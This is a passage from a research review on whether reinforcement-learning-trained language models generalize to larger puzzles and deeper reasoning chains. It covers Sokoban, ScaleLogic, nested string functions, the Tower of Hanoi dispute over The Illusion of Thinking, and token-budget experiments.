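Their method adds a second signal to the reward for winning. After each move, a solver calculates how much work remains. In Sokoban and Rush Hour, a move one step closer to the solution scores +1, a wasted move scores 0 and a harmful move scores a negative number. The researchers rescale these values and add them to the advantage, so that training can favour good moves even in a game the model loses. They compared this with GRPO and DAPO, which used only the final result. Each entry below gives the success rate in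 the training setting, followed by the rate in the harder one.

| Game | Base model | GRPO | DAPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 44.3% → 16.8% | 71.3% → 30.5% | 71.9% → 31.3% | 77.0% → 34.8% |
| Minesweeper | 4.5% → 0.4% | 9.7% → 0.5% | 29.8% → 7.3% | 44.7% → 11.0% |
| Rush Hour | 1.1% → 0.5% | 53.8% → 26.7% | 32.5% → 17.4% | 64.7% → 39.5% |

Training with CAST made the model much better at Sokoban, but a larger grid reduced its success almost as sharply as it had before training. The base model's success rate in the harder setting was 38% of its rate in the easier one, compared with 45% after training.

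The larger puzzles are also harder, so the drop may not come from leaving the training range. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that the researchers did not train on these games, fell from 82.5% to 51.5% in Sokoban. If walls are ignored, two boxes and a player can stand on a 6 × 6 grid in 21,420 ways, compared with 847,504 ways for three boxes and a player on a 7 × 7 grid.

In Minesweeper, by contrast, Opus 4.6 fell only from 64.6% to 55.3%, while the CAST model lost three quarters of its success rate. The share of cells with mines was nearly the same in both settings, at 19% and 20%, so density is unlikely to explain the CAST model's drop. Some boards require a guess, so even perfect play would not reach 100%, but that limit applies equally to Opus 4.6. The CAST model's decline therefore looks more like a weakness in how it plays than a result of harder boards.

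### How far these tests go beyond training

The table compares average accuracy at the largest size in training with accuracy at the largest test size.

| Puzzle | Model | Training range | Largest test size | Size ratio | Accuracy at largest training size | Accuracy at largest test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3–4 numbers | 6 numbers | 1.5 | 82% | 10% |
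| Countdown | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 3–4 numbers | 6 numbers | 1.5 | 81% | 18% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3–4 numbers | 6 numbers | 1.5 | 86% | 17% |
| Knights and knaves | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3–7 people | 8 people | 1.14 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 × 2 cube | Qwen2.5, 3 billion, SCOUT | 3 turns | 5 turns | 1.67 | 90% | 45% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3, 4 billion, CAST | 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 1.5 | 77% | 35% |
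| Minesweeper | Qwen3, 4 billion, CAST | 36 cells | 49 cells | 1.36 | 45% | 11% |
| Rush Hour | Qwen3, 4 billion, CAST | 7 vehicles | 9 vehicles | 1.29 | 65% | 40% |

None of these ratios reaches 2, and the ratio for the 12-person logic puzzle was only 1.09. The results in the table therefore would not reveal a heuristic that works only up to twice the training size. The cube models that trained on one or two turns were tested at ratios of up to 5, but their success rate fell to 12% at the largest ratio.

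A small ratio can still be a large step when the number of candidates grows quickly, as it does in Countdown. Accuracy beyond the training sizes is highest on knights and knaves, but that test also has the smallest ratio in the table, and adding one person only doubles the number of assignments. Testing Countdown at a ratio of 2 would require eight numbers. The models already get most six-number puzzles wrong, so their scores with eight would probably be too close to zero to distinguish one method from another.

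## Results on longer chains and deeper proofs

Chains of steps get harder much more gradually as they get longer than Countdown puzzles do as they get larger, so researchers can test models on chains two, three or four times as long as those in training and still see scores above zero. The most detailed experiment of this kind uses ScaleLogic, the puzzle of if-then rules that Wang and colleagues built.

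### How ScaleLogic builds a puzzle

The generator works backwards from a conclusion such as "Alice is abcde", which uses a made-up word so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. It adds a rule that implies the conclusion, such as "if Alice is bcdef, Alice is abcde", then a rule that implies "Alice is bcdef", and so on until the proof has D levels. The statements at the bottom become the given facts. Every new rule introduces new made-up words, so each statement has only one possible proof.

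The generator makes four proofs in this way, one for each answer option, and breaks three of them. It breaks a proof by deleting one of its facts or rules, chosen at random. In logics that include "not", it sometimes reverses a statement in the chosen fact or rule instead. It also adds up to five distracting rules that prove none of the options, and shuffles all the sentences. The model has to say which option follows, and a random guess is right 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check 1,000 puzzles from every configuration, and each had exactly one provable option.

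Proof depth is independent of the kind of logic, which has five levels. The simplest has only if-then rules with one condition. The second adds "and", so a rule can require two conditions. The third adds "not". The fourth adds "or", so a rule may establish only that Alice is a cat or a dog, and the solver has to rule one out or show that both lead to the same conclusion. The fifth adds rules that hold for anyone, which a proof can apply to more than one person. With two conditions per rule, a full proof tree would double in size with each added level of depth, but a cap on the number of rules prevents this.

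### The cost of training to a given depth

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using DAPO. For each maximum depth D, they trained a separate model on puzzles spread evenly over depths 1 to D, typically 100,000 of them, and used each puzzle only once. They counted the training steps T that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on 1,000 new puzzles. In every logic, the results closely fitted

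T = a × D^γ,

where a is a constant and the exponent γ measures how fast the cost grows. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of steps by 2^γ.

| Logic | Largest D | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 96 | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| With "and" | 28 | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" | 28 | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| With "or" | 20 | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| With "for all" | 14 | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

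In the simplest logic, the model needed 12 training steps for depth D = 16 and 80 for D = 96, so six times the depth took just under seven times the training. With all the operators, it needed 98 steps for D = 8 and 414 for D = 14. Text length doesn't explain the difference, because the simple puzzles at D = 96 are about 3,000 tokens long, four times as long as the full-logic puzzles at D = 8, and the model still learned them in fewer steps.

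Counting steps understates the compute required, because deeper puzzles are longer and the model writes longer answers to them. When compute is measured in arithmetic operations, the exponents range from 1.44 to 3.12, and doubling the depth in the full logic takes almost nine times as many operations. The order of the five logics was the same for a model with 8 billion parameters. Each fit uses only a few depths, mostly with one run per depth, so Wang and colleagues present the formula as a description of the range they tested, not as a law that holds at any depth.

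These exponents describe how hard it is to learn depths that are in the training data, not whether the model can solve deeper puzzles. A model might also reach the 90% threshold without being able to solve puzzles of depth D. If the test puzzles had the same mix of depths as the training puzzles, as the description suggests, a model could score 90.6% at D = 96 by solving every puzzle up to depth 84 and guessing on the rest.

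### Shallow puzzles first, all depths together, or only the deepest

In the logic with "and", Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training up to the same maximum depth, D. *Uniform* training mixes all depths from the start. *Curriculum* training begins with depths 1 to 8 and adds four more whenever the model's recent accuracy reaches 70%, while keeping the shallower puzzles in the mix. *Hardest-only* training uses only puzzles of depth D. They ran each method three times at every depth.

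| Training | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling D | Cost of tripling D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |
| Uniform | 1.70 | 3.2 times | 6.5 times |
| Hardest only | 2.36 | 5.1 times | 13.4 times |

The advantage of including shallow puzzles grows with depth, as one would expect from Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem on short chains. In the full logic, a curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

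During training, each model switched from short answers to long written reasoning, and its accuracy rose soon afterwards. With a curriculum, the switch came at a similar stage for every maximum depth D. With the other two methods, it came later as D increased, with an especially long delay between D = 20 and D = 24 under uniform training. The curriculum may help because the model first needs to discover on shallow puzzles that long reasoning improves accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

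The algorithm also mattered, with an exponent of 2.05 for plain GRPO and 1.70 for DAPO. All of these comparisons measure how quickly a model learns the depths it trains on, so a curriculum that reaches depth 24 sooner could still produce a model that fails at depth 30.

### Depths the model never trained on

To test beyond the training range, Wang and colleagues used the full logic and models trained to different maximum depths. They raised the token budget from 8,192 to 32,768 to leave room for deeper proofs.

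Models trained only on shallow puzzles lost accuracy quickly as test depth increased. Training on deeper puzzles consistently extended the range of depths a model could handle, but the range was always limited. The accuracy curves of the two deepest models, trained to depths 12 and 14, coincided when plotted against test depth divided by training depth. Both fell to about chance at roughly three times the training depth, or depths 36 and 42.

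A lookup covering only the training depths could not produce this pattern by itself. Accumulated errors could explain the threefold limit.

The trained model scored 40% at depth 28, which is twice the maximum depth it trained on if, as seems likely, this was the model trained to depth 14. Its ability at depth 28 almost certainly came from training, since the base model averaged only 34% on puzzles of depths 1 to 8. Wang and colleagues also tested six other models without training them on the puzzle, using 30 puzzles at each depth. Of these, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about a hundred times larger than the trained model, matched its score at depth 28.

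However, a model can score 40% without completing any proof of that depth. In the simplest logic, a chain of depth D consists of D rules and one fact. Suppose a model can trace each option back through at most 15 of these statements, enough for any chain up to depth 14. At depth 29, each chain originally had 30 statements, so the model has an even chance of finding the gap in each broken one. If it rejects the options where it finds a gap and guesses among the rest, it will be right 47% of the time at depth 29 and 37% at depth 44. Proofs in the full logic are more complicated, but a model can still reject options there by finding a gap near the end.

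The calculation also makes the result at three times the training depth look worse. A model that could still trace part of each chain should score above chance there, so a fixed limit on how many steps it can trace cannot be the only problem. Perhaps the model makes errors even in the part of the proof it can normally handle, or loses track of the much longer list of rules.

Together, the two findings mean that doubling the proof depth at which a model fails requires doubling the depth in training, which takes six times as many steps in the full logic. If the formula continued to hold, training to depth 28 would take about 2,500 steps, compared with 414 for depth 14.

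### Nested functions

Chains can also consist of operations on text. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions that change a string in a fixed way. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes", and another reverses the string, turning "tihes" into "sehit". In each puzzle, the model must work out the result of several nested functions, and the number of functions is the puzzle's size.

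The functions have names like func_16 that reveal nothing about what they do. Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They showed it the definitions while it wrote solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on them with the definitions removed. Training a model on its own correct answers is called *rejection fine-tuning*. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that gave only the functions' names. They trained on nestings of one half of the functions and tested on nestings of the other half, so the model had never seen the tested combinations.

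| Second stage of training | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

The model trained on single functions was accurate enough on them that it could have done much better on longer nestings. If it had applied three functions one after another with 90% accuracy each, it would have solved 73% of the three-function puzzles. It solved hardly any, so it was evidently not applying them one after another. Training on pairs changed this, and the improvement carried over to nestings of three and four functions, which are 1.5 and 2 times as long as the pairs. There was even some improvement with five.

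Accuracy still fell quickly. If errors are independent, a score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, and the scores with three and four functions correspond to 65% and 62%. Most of the drop in per-function accuracy therefore came with the first step beyond the training range. Part of the drop may come from functions that lengthen the strings. One puts double brackets around every character, which turns 10 characters into 50, and a second use turns those into 250. A function applied late in a long nesting may therefore have a much harder input than any in training.

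*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained and tested models on chains of four string functions. After training on examples of combined functions and then with reinforcement learning, the models reached about 61% with functions that keep the string's length and about 50% with a larger set that includes functions that change it. The larger set has 21 functions instead of 11, so changes in string length may not account for the whole difference.

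Yuan and colleagues also used another language model to sort the errors on puzzles with three functions. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for instance by applying only one of the functions, and over a third misread its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and 55% of answers followed the right structure but got a function wrong.

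This experiment is also among the better evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability instead of only making a model succeed more often at what it could already do. With one or two functions, the model before reinforcement learning caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, likewise found that a model trained with reinforcement learning on a puzzle about rewriting strings of symbols solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

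The skill also carried over to Countdown. A model that had practised the basics of both tasks scored about 17% on puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions alone, it scored 35%. With four numbers it reached only about 6%, and a model with no earlier practice in Countdown failed completely.

### New combinations at the same depth

A nesting of four functions is both longer than one of three and a combination the model has not seen. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate these effects. It uses 24 of the same string functions and adds ten *routing* patterns, which determine where each function gets its input. In f(g(x), h(x)), for example, f receives the results of g and h.

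In one experiment, researchers trained models on combinations of two and three functions, first by having them copy worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on combinations from training and on new ones of the same depths.

| Stage | 2 functions, seen | 2 functions, new | 3 functions, seen | 3 functions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 91% | 30% | 83% | 22% |
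| Then reinforcement learning | 99% | 67% | 98% | 55% |

Even after reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 43 points when the combination changed but the chain still had three functions. In another experiment, a model trained only at depth 3 scored 42.6% on new combinations at depth 4. The two experiments used different training data, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent failure on longer chains comes from unfamiliar combinations. A test of longer chains should therefore include new combinations at the training depth as a control. Without it, a drop from 98% to 43% would look like the effect of one extra function.

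Kong and colleagues tested the depth-3 models at every depth from 1 to 8 and found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new combinations by an average of about 40 points over worked solutions alone. Accuracy on single functions rose by a similar amount, although the models had practised them only inside longer nestings. Results on new combinations were best when none of the combinations used in reinforcement learning appeared in the worked solutions, and worst when all of them did. Leaving four of the functions out of the worked solutions lowered accuracy on new three-function combinations after reinforcement learning from 55% to 36%.

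### Practising skills separately or together

Small training puzzles can contain the individual steps of a larger puzzle without the links between them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on single steps with training on sequences of steps, using tasks on five data structures. For a list, a single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 in [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, and only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3], is scored.

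They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on either single-step or combined tasks, for the same number of steps, at lengths 5 to 10, and tested it at lengths up to 30. The size ratio is 3 for both tasks, but length is the size of the initial input to a single operation in a single-step task and the number of operations in a combined task.

Training on combined tasks improved performance on both single steps and combined tasks. Training on single steps often helped with single steps but gave little or no improvement on combined tasks. The gap between the two kinds of training was small when the model only had to repeat insertions, larger when insertions and deletions alternated, and largest on a task that required working out several branches and then merging their results. On that task, all the models were nearly perfect at the single steps, but the model trained only on those steps soon fell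 to almost zero as the combined tasks got longer. The model trained on combined tasks did much better but also declined sharply with length. As with the lopsided expressions in Countdown, how the steps depend on one another matters as well as how many there are.

He and colleagues give two reasons for the one-way transfer. First, errors compound over a longer sequence. Second, single-step practice always starts from a clean input from the puzzle, but in a combined task the model must continue from its own intermediate results, which may look different from anything in the single-step data.

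Several other experiments had similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, even though they often scored above 69% on each skill alone. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills may not help with tasks that combine them. Kong and colleagues started with a model that had copied worked solutions at depth 3 and scored 4.8% at depth 4. Its depth-4 score rose to 14.8% after 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions and routing patterns, but to 42.6% when the 300 steps were instead on depth-3 combinations.

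*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea on ordinary mathematics. It joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Some models trained on the original problems and others on the joined pairs, and both groups were tested on chains of three problems.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
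| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The size ratio is only 1.5 for the models trained on pairs. The models trained on single problems still did fairly well, but they had probably seen multi-step problems in earlier training, unlike a model that has just learned what func_16 does.

### Learning from worked solutions

In most of these puzzles, models that learned from correct solutions did worse on longer chains than models that learned from rewards. Yuan and colleagues' rejection fine-tuning on pairs hardly worked, even on new pairs. In He and colleagues' combined tasks, a model trained on solutions from a template did well at the lengths in training, but its performance fell sharply on longer ones, where performance fell less with reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then levelled off.

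ScaleLogic shows why a test inside the training range would miss this. Wang and colleagues trained two models with the full logic and D = 8, one on complete proofs and the other by reinforcement learning, using the same number of training answers for each. The model trained on proofs scored 97.3% on new puzzles of the same depths, against 90.3% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. But the proof-trained model's average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while reinforcement learning raised that average to 55.7%. The researchers did not compare the two on deeper ScaleLogic puzzles, so these results show a loss of general ability but not whether the proof-trained model would also do worse at greater depth.

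The model trained by reinforcement learning made about 50 statements per correct answer, compared with fewer than 7 for the model that copied proofs. An automated check showed that 94.6% of these roughly 50 statements were true, and that in 89.4% of correct answers the earlier statements supported the conclusion. Most of the correct answers at trained depths therefore came from derivations rather than guesses, even though the reward depended only on the final choice. The proofs that the other model copied included the successful derivation but not the search that led to it. On deeper puzzles, knowing how to search could matter more than knowing what a finished proof looks like.

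### When the answer is a program

Sun, Cao and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming problems from 2025, to find out whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new algorithms. The model writes a program instead of carrying out every step itself, which removes one difficulty of longer chains. A correct loop takes no more tokens to write for a thousand repetitions than for ten, and the computer runs it without errors. If the program fails on a larger case, the method is probably wrong.

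On some problem families, the model failed every one of many attempts before training. During training, its reward stayed close to zero for a long time, then rose abruptly as the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. At least a few answers must have earned a different reward from the rest during the flat period, because GRPO learns from differences in reward. A researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that the model could not learn these problems.

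The models' learned skills carried over to the same kinds of problem with harder parameters, which is the closest equivalent to a larger puzzle. The models solved 60 to 70% of the problems on some new combinations of familiar elements, but almost none with qualitatively new dynamics, where the rules for how things change over time call for a different approach. A correct program can stay almost the same when the parameters get harder, but new dynamics require a new program. The difference in results suggests that the models had learned programs that generalize to some extent, but not how to invent others.

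### Agreement and conflict between the experiments

Across the experiments, practice on combined steps extends to somewhat longer combinations, and practice on single steps usually does not. The results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps in the first place. Yuan and colleagues' model had seen only single functions before reinforcement learning, which taught it to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of arithmetic problems in a finite number system, and notes the conflict. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had already copied solutions to chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had copied only solutions to single problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%. A warm-up on examples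 of combined functions brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half as many training tokens.

Differences in the length of the training chains could explain much of this conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which their starting model sometimes solved, so there were successes to reward from the start. A model that has never combined functions will almost never solve a chain of four by chance. If so, reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps when the first chains are short enough to solve occasionally, but needs worked examples when they are longer. Training *Select and Improve*'s model on chains of two, without any worked chains beforehand, would test this directly.

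The studies also disagree, to a lesser extent, about the effect of practice on single steps. It raised accuracy at depth 4 by 10 points for Kong and colleagues but barely helped beyond pairs of functions for Yuan and colleagues. Kong and colleagues' model had already been trained to copy worked solutions with three functions, so it had some ability to combine them, and applying each function more reliably could improve its accuracy.

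At twice their training depth, the ScaleLogic and string models each solve perhaps one puzzle in five or fewer by a complete chain of steps. Their raw scores seem to differ most in how far the skill extends. ScaleLogic models stay above chance until nearly three times their training depth, while the string model falls to about 15% at twice its own. But ScaleLogic scores include lucky guesses, which are almost impossible on the string puzzles. Correcting ScaleLogic's 40% at depth 28, twice the training depth, for a 25% chance of guessing right gives 20%, and partial elimination of the answer options could account for some of that.

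## Telling a missing algorithm from a full token budget or accumulated slips

A model that follows a correct procedure and rarely makes a mistake can still fail almost every large puzzle. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, independently of the other moves, and a single wrong move makes the solution fail. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then 0.999 raised to the number of moves.

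| Discs | Moves | Chance of solving |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model uses the same algorithm with 12 discs as with 7, but a reader could easily conclude from its scores that its method stops working at about 10. A token budget can make the drop even sharper. At 10 tokens per move, a budget of 16,384 tokens fits the 10-disc solution but not the 11-disc one, so accuracy would fall from 36% with 10 discs to zero with 11.

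### A check for accumulated slips

If slips are independent, one measured score determines the rest of the curve. A model that solves a share A of the puzzles with T steps should solve a share

A^(T′/T)

of the puzzles with T′ steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, where another disc roughly doubles the number of moves, the predicted accuracy is about the square of the accuracy with one disc fewer. A researcher can measure accuracy inside the training range, draw the predicted curve and see whether the scores at larger sizes fall clearly below it. In a multiple-choice puzzle, the scores first need correcting for chance.

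The prediction depends on how precisely the score on smaller puzzles is measured. With three discs, the model in the table scores 99.3%, which is hard to distinguish from 100% with a few hundred answers. With seven discs it scores 88%. A sample of 200 answers would give that score to within about 4.5 points, but the prediction for 10 discs would still range from 23% to 53%. Scoring single moves gives a better estimate, because each seven-disc answer contains up to 127 of them.

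The calculation assumes that slips are independent, that a step is equally reliable at every size, and that the model does not correct itself. If slips are not independent, the real curve is usually higher than the predicted one. For example, if half of a model's answers follow a perfect method and the other half a useless one, its accuracy stays at 50% at every size. Self-correction doesn't make the prediction less accurate if it works equally well at all sizes, because the measured score already includes it.

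A score well below the curve can therefore rule out a constant rate of slips, but it does not show what lowered the score instead. Single steps may become less reliable in larger puzzles, the puzzle may take more steps than the researcher counted, or the token limit may cut answers off. The model may also lack a method for that size or have stopped using the one it has.

### What the check suggests about ScaleLogic

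In ScaleLogic, Wang and colleagues' puzzle of if-then rules, accuracy fell to about chance at three times the training depth. The check can show whether accumulated slips are a plausible cause. Suppose the model trained to depth 14 reached the 90% threshold on an even mix of depths 1 to 14, and the 40% score at depth 28 came from that same model. The predictions below include the 25% chance of guessing correctly.

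| | Depth 28 | Depth 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if steps grow in proportion to depth | 68% | 58% |
| Predicted, if steps grow with the square of depth | 40% | 27% |
| Measured | 40% | about 25% |

Slips alone cannot explain the decline if doubling a proof's depth doubles the number of steps, but they would produce a decline close to the observed one if it quadruples the number of steps. The number of steps could grow that fast because proofs in the full logic can branch and the model also has to search among the answer options. Counting the statements in the model's correct answers at each depth would show how fast it grows.

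Slips would also explain why the curves for training depths 12 and 14 coincided when plotted against the ratio of test depth to training depth. If both models had about 90% accuracy within their training ranges, the model trained to depth 14 must have made fewer slips per step, by just enough to make the curves match. The threefold limit would then depend on how accurate the models were when training stopped, and further training on the same depths should raise it.

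### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about these explanations concerns models that had already been released. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. They sampled 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

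| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one free space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of N blocks | roughly proportional to N |

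In every puzzle, accuracy declined as N grew and then collapsed to about zero. On small instances, the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek matched or beat the reasoning versions with fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, but they also collapsed at larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight discs, while in river crossing it mostly came at three pairs.

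The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger until shortly before the collapse, then shrank, even though most answers were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

Petty, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in a different puzzle in *RELIC* (July 2026). The model receives a set of grammar rules and a string of up to 50 symbols, and has to decide whether the rules can generate the string. The work required by standard methods grows with the cube of the string's length. In the researchers' spring 2025 tests, the token use of o3 and o4-mini peaked at about 10% of the limit and then fell as the strings got longer. A larger budget would not have helped, because the models left most of the existing one unused.

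Giving the models an algorithm did not help either. When Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping to the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure rather than finding it. The evidence from checker jumping is weaker because its pseudocode describes a search that tries legal moves and backs up from dead ends, and a model would still have to do that search.

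### The objections and the reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. One objection was to the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. But most models failed before nine discs, as Lawsen acknowledges. His revised explanation is that models cut their answers short before the limit forces them to. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

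Shojaee and colleagues replied that the errors come too early for the length of the answer to be the cause. With 8 discs, the first failure typically came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with 10 discs at around move 100 out of 1,023. Abbreviating the answer would not explain an illegal move at that point. Counting illegal moves and unfinished lists separately would show how many failures each explanation covers.

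Lawsen also raised the problem of slips, applying the formula above to tokens instead of moves. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time would complete 10,000 tokens without an error less than 37% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested this idea on DeepSeek-R1 by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable token. If sampling alone had caused the errors, this setting should have prevented the collapse.

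Setting the temperature to zero did not improve R1's results. In the Tower of Hanoi, R1 failed with eight discs at temperature zero, but with normal sampling it scored 18.2% at eight and collapsed at nine. In blocks world, it failed with four blocks at temperature zero but scored 44.1% with sampling. The test rules out slips that come only from unlucky sampling, but not slips where the model's most likely token is itself wrong. The Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of discs, so at temperature zero R1 gives essentially the same answer every time, and a single wrong token is enough for a score of zero.

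R1's sampled scores are compatible with accumulated slips. A score of 18.2% with eight discs predicts about 3% with nine, and at that rate 25 answers would all be wrong 43% of the time.

Claude's results fit this explanation less well. Its accuracy was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, but close to zero with eight. If slips at a constant rate had brought the eight-disc score down to 5%, the five-disc score would have been only about 69%. Claude's first failure also came earlier with 12 discs (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100). Its reliability per move evidently depended on the puzzle. Larger puzzles may be harder to keep track of, since models usually list the moves of a long solution without writing down the position after each one. Claude may also have remembered the short solutions without being able to apply the rule behind them.

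Lawsen's objection to the river-crossing puzzles was correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat for three people, so the models had scored zero on impossible instances. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes and also stopped the Tower of Hanoi at 12 discs. The mistake does not explain the failures with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

The blocks world prompt had a similar problem. Lawsen pointed out that it asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, although the scoring accepted any valid one. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

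Finally, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state a general algorithm for a puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve move by move with eight discs. But this program appears in many textbooks, so they may have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues reject programs as answers because they want to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

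The models in this dispute date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which their accuracy collapsed don't show what current models can do.

### Moving one disc at a time

If the models failed because they lost track of the discs, showing them the position after every move should help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. The model moved one disc at a time by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The prompt also contained all earlier moves. The tests used up to eight discs and compared the results with those of the same models writing the whole solution at once.

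Performance collapsed at fewer discs than before. The models often returned to positions they had already visited and got stuck in loops. With eight discs, they continued from such a position as they had before about 40% of the time. As the number of discs grew, their choices became less like both the shortest solution and random play.

Accumulated slips are an unlikely explanation here, because every legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone. A model that knew the right move from any position and chose it 99% of the time would lose a few moves to each slip and still finish. The loops suggest these models had no reliable rule for positions away from the usual solution. Su and colleagues suspect that writing the whole solution at once had let the models rely on sequences remembered from training.

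Su and colleagues ran each condition of the experiment only once and did not include the reasoning versions of these models in the interactive test. The growing list of earlier moves may also have distracted the models, so the comparison does not show how they would have done with only the current position.

### Models with undisclosed training

None of these tests can strictly show whether a model can solve puzzles larger than those it trained on, because outsiders do not know which sizes those were. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs may have trained on ten, and one that fails river crossing with three pairs may never have trained on more than two.

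Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in river crossing, even though the 11-trip solution for three pairs has a much smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi solution. They suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the gap in performance reflects the training data as much as the difficulty of the puzzles.

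Generating new instances solves only part of this problem. Petty and colleagues create random grammars, so a model has almost certainly never trained on the exact combination of grammar and string, but it could still have trained on similar puzzles of the same size.

Tests of commercial models remain useful for comparing conditions, such as the same model with and without the current position. To test strictly on puzzles larger than those in training, researchers have to control the training themselves, as Song and colleagues did with their tower puzzles. Two studies that control at least the reinforcement learning stage address the token budget and position tracking directly.

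### Training a model to use more tokens

A larger token budget helps only if the model can use it, and *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most open reasoning models cannot. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy hardly rose when the researchers increased the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets.

The e3 method relies on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In Countdown, a model can easily work out whether an expression equals the target, even if it needs many attempts to find one that does. If each attempt fails with probability p and the model always recognises a success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is p^k. With p = 0.9, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of forty succeeds 98.5% of the time. More attempts therefore make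 success more likely, unlike the extra steps in a long Hanoi solution, each of which could introduce an error.

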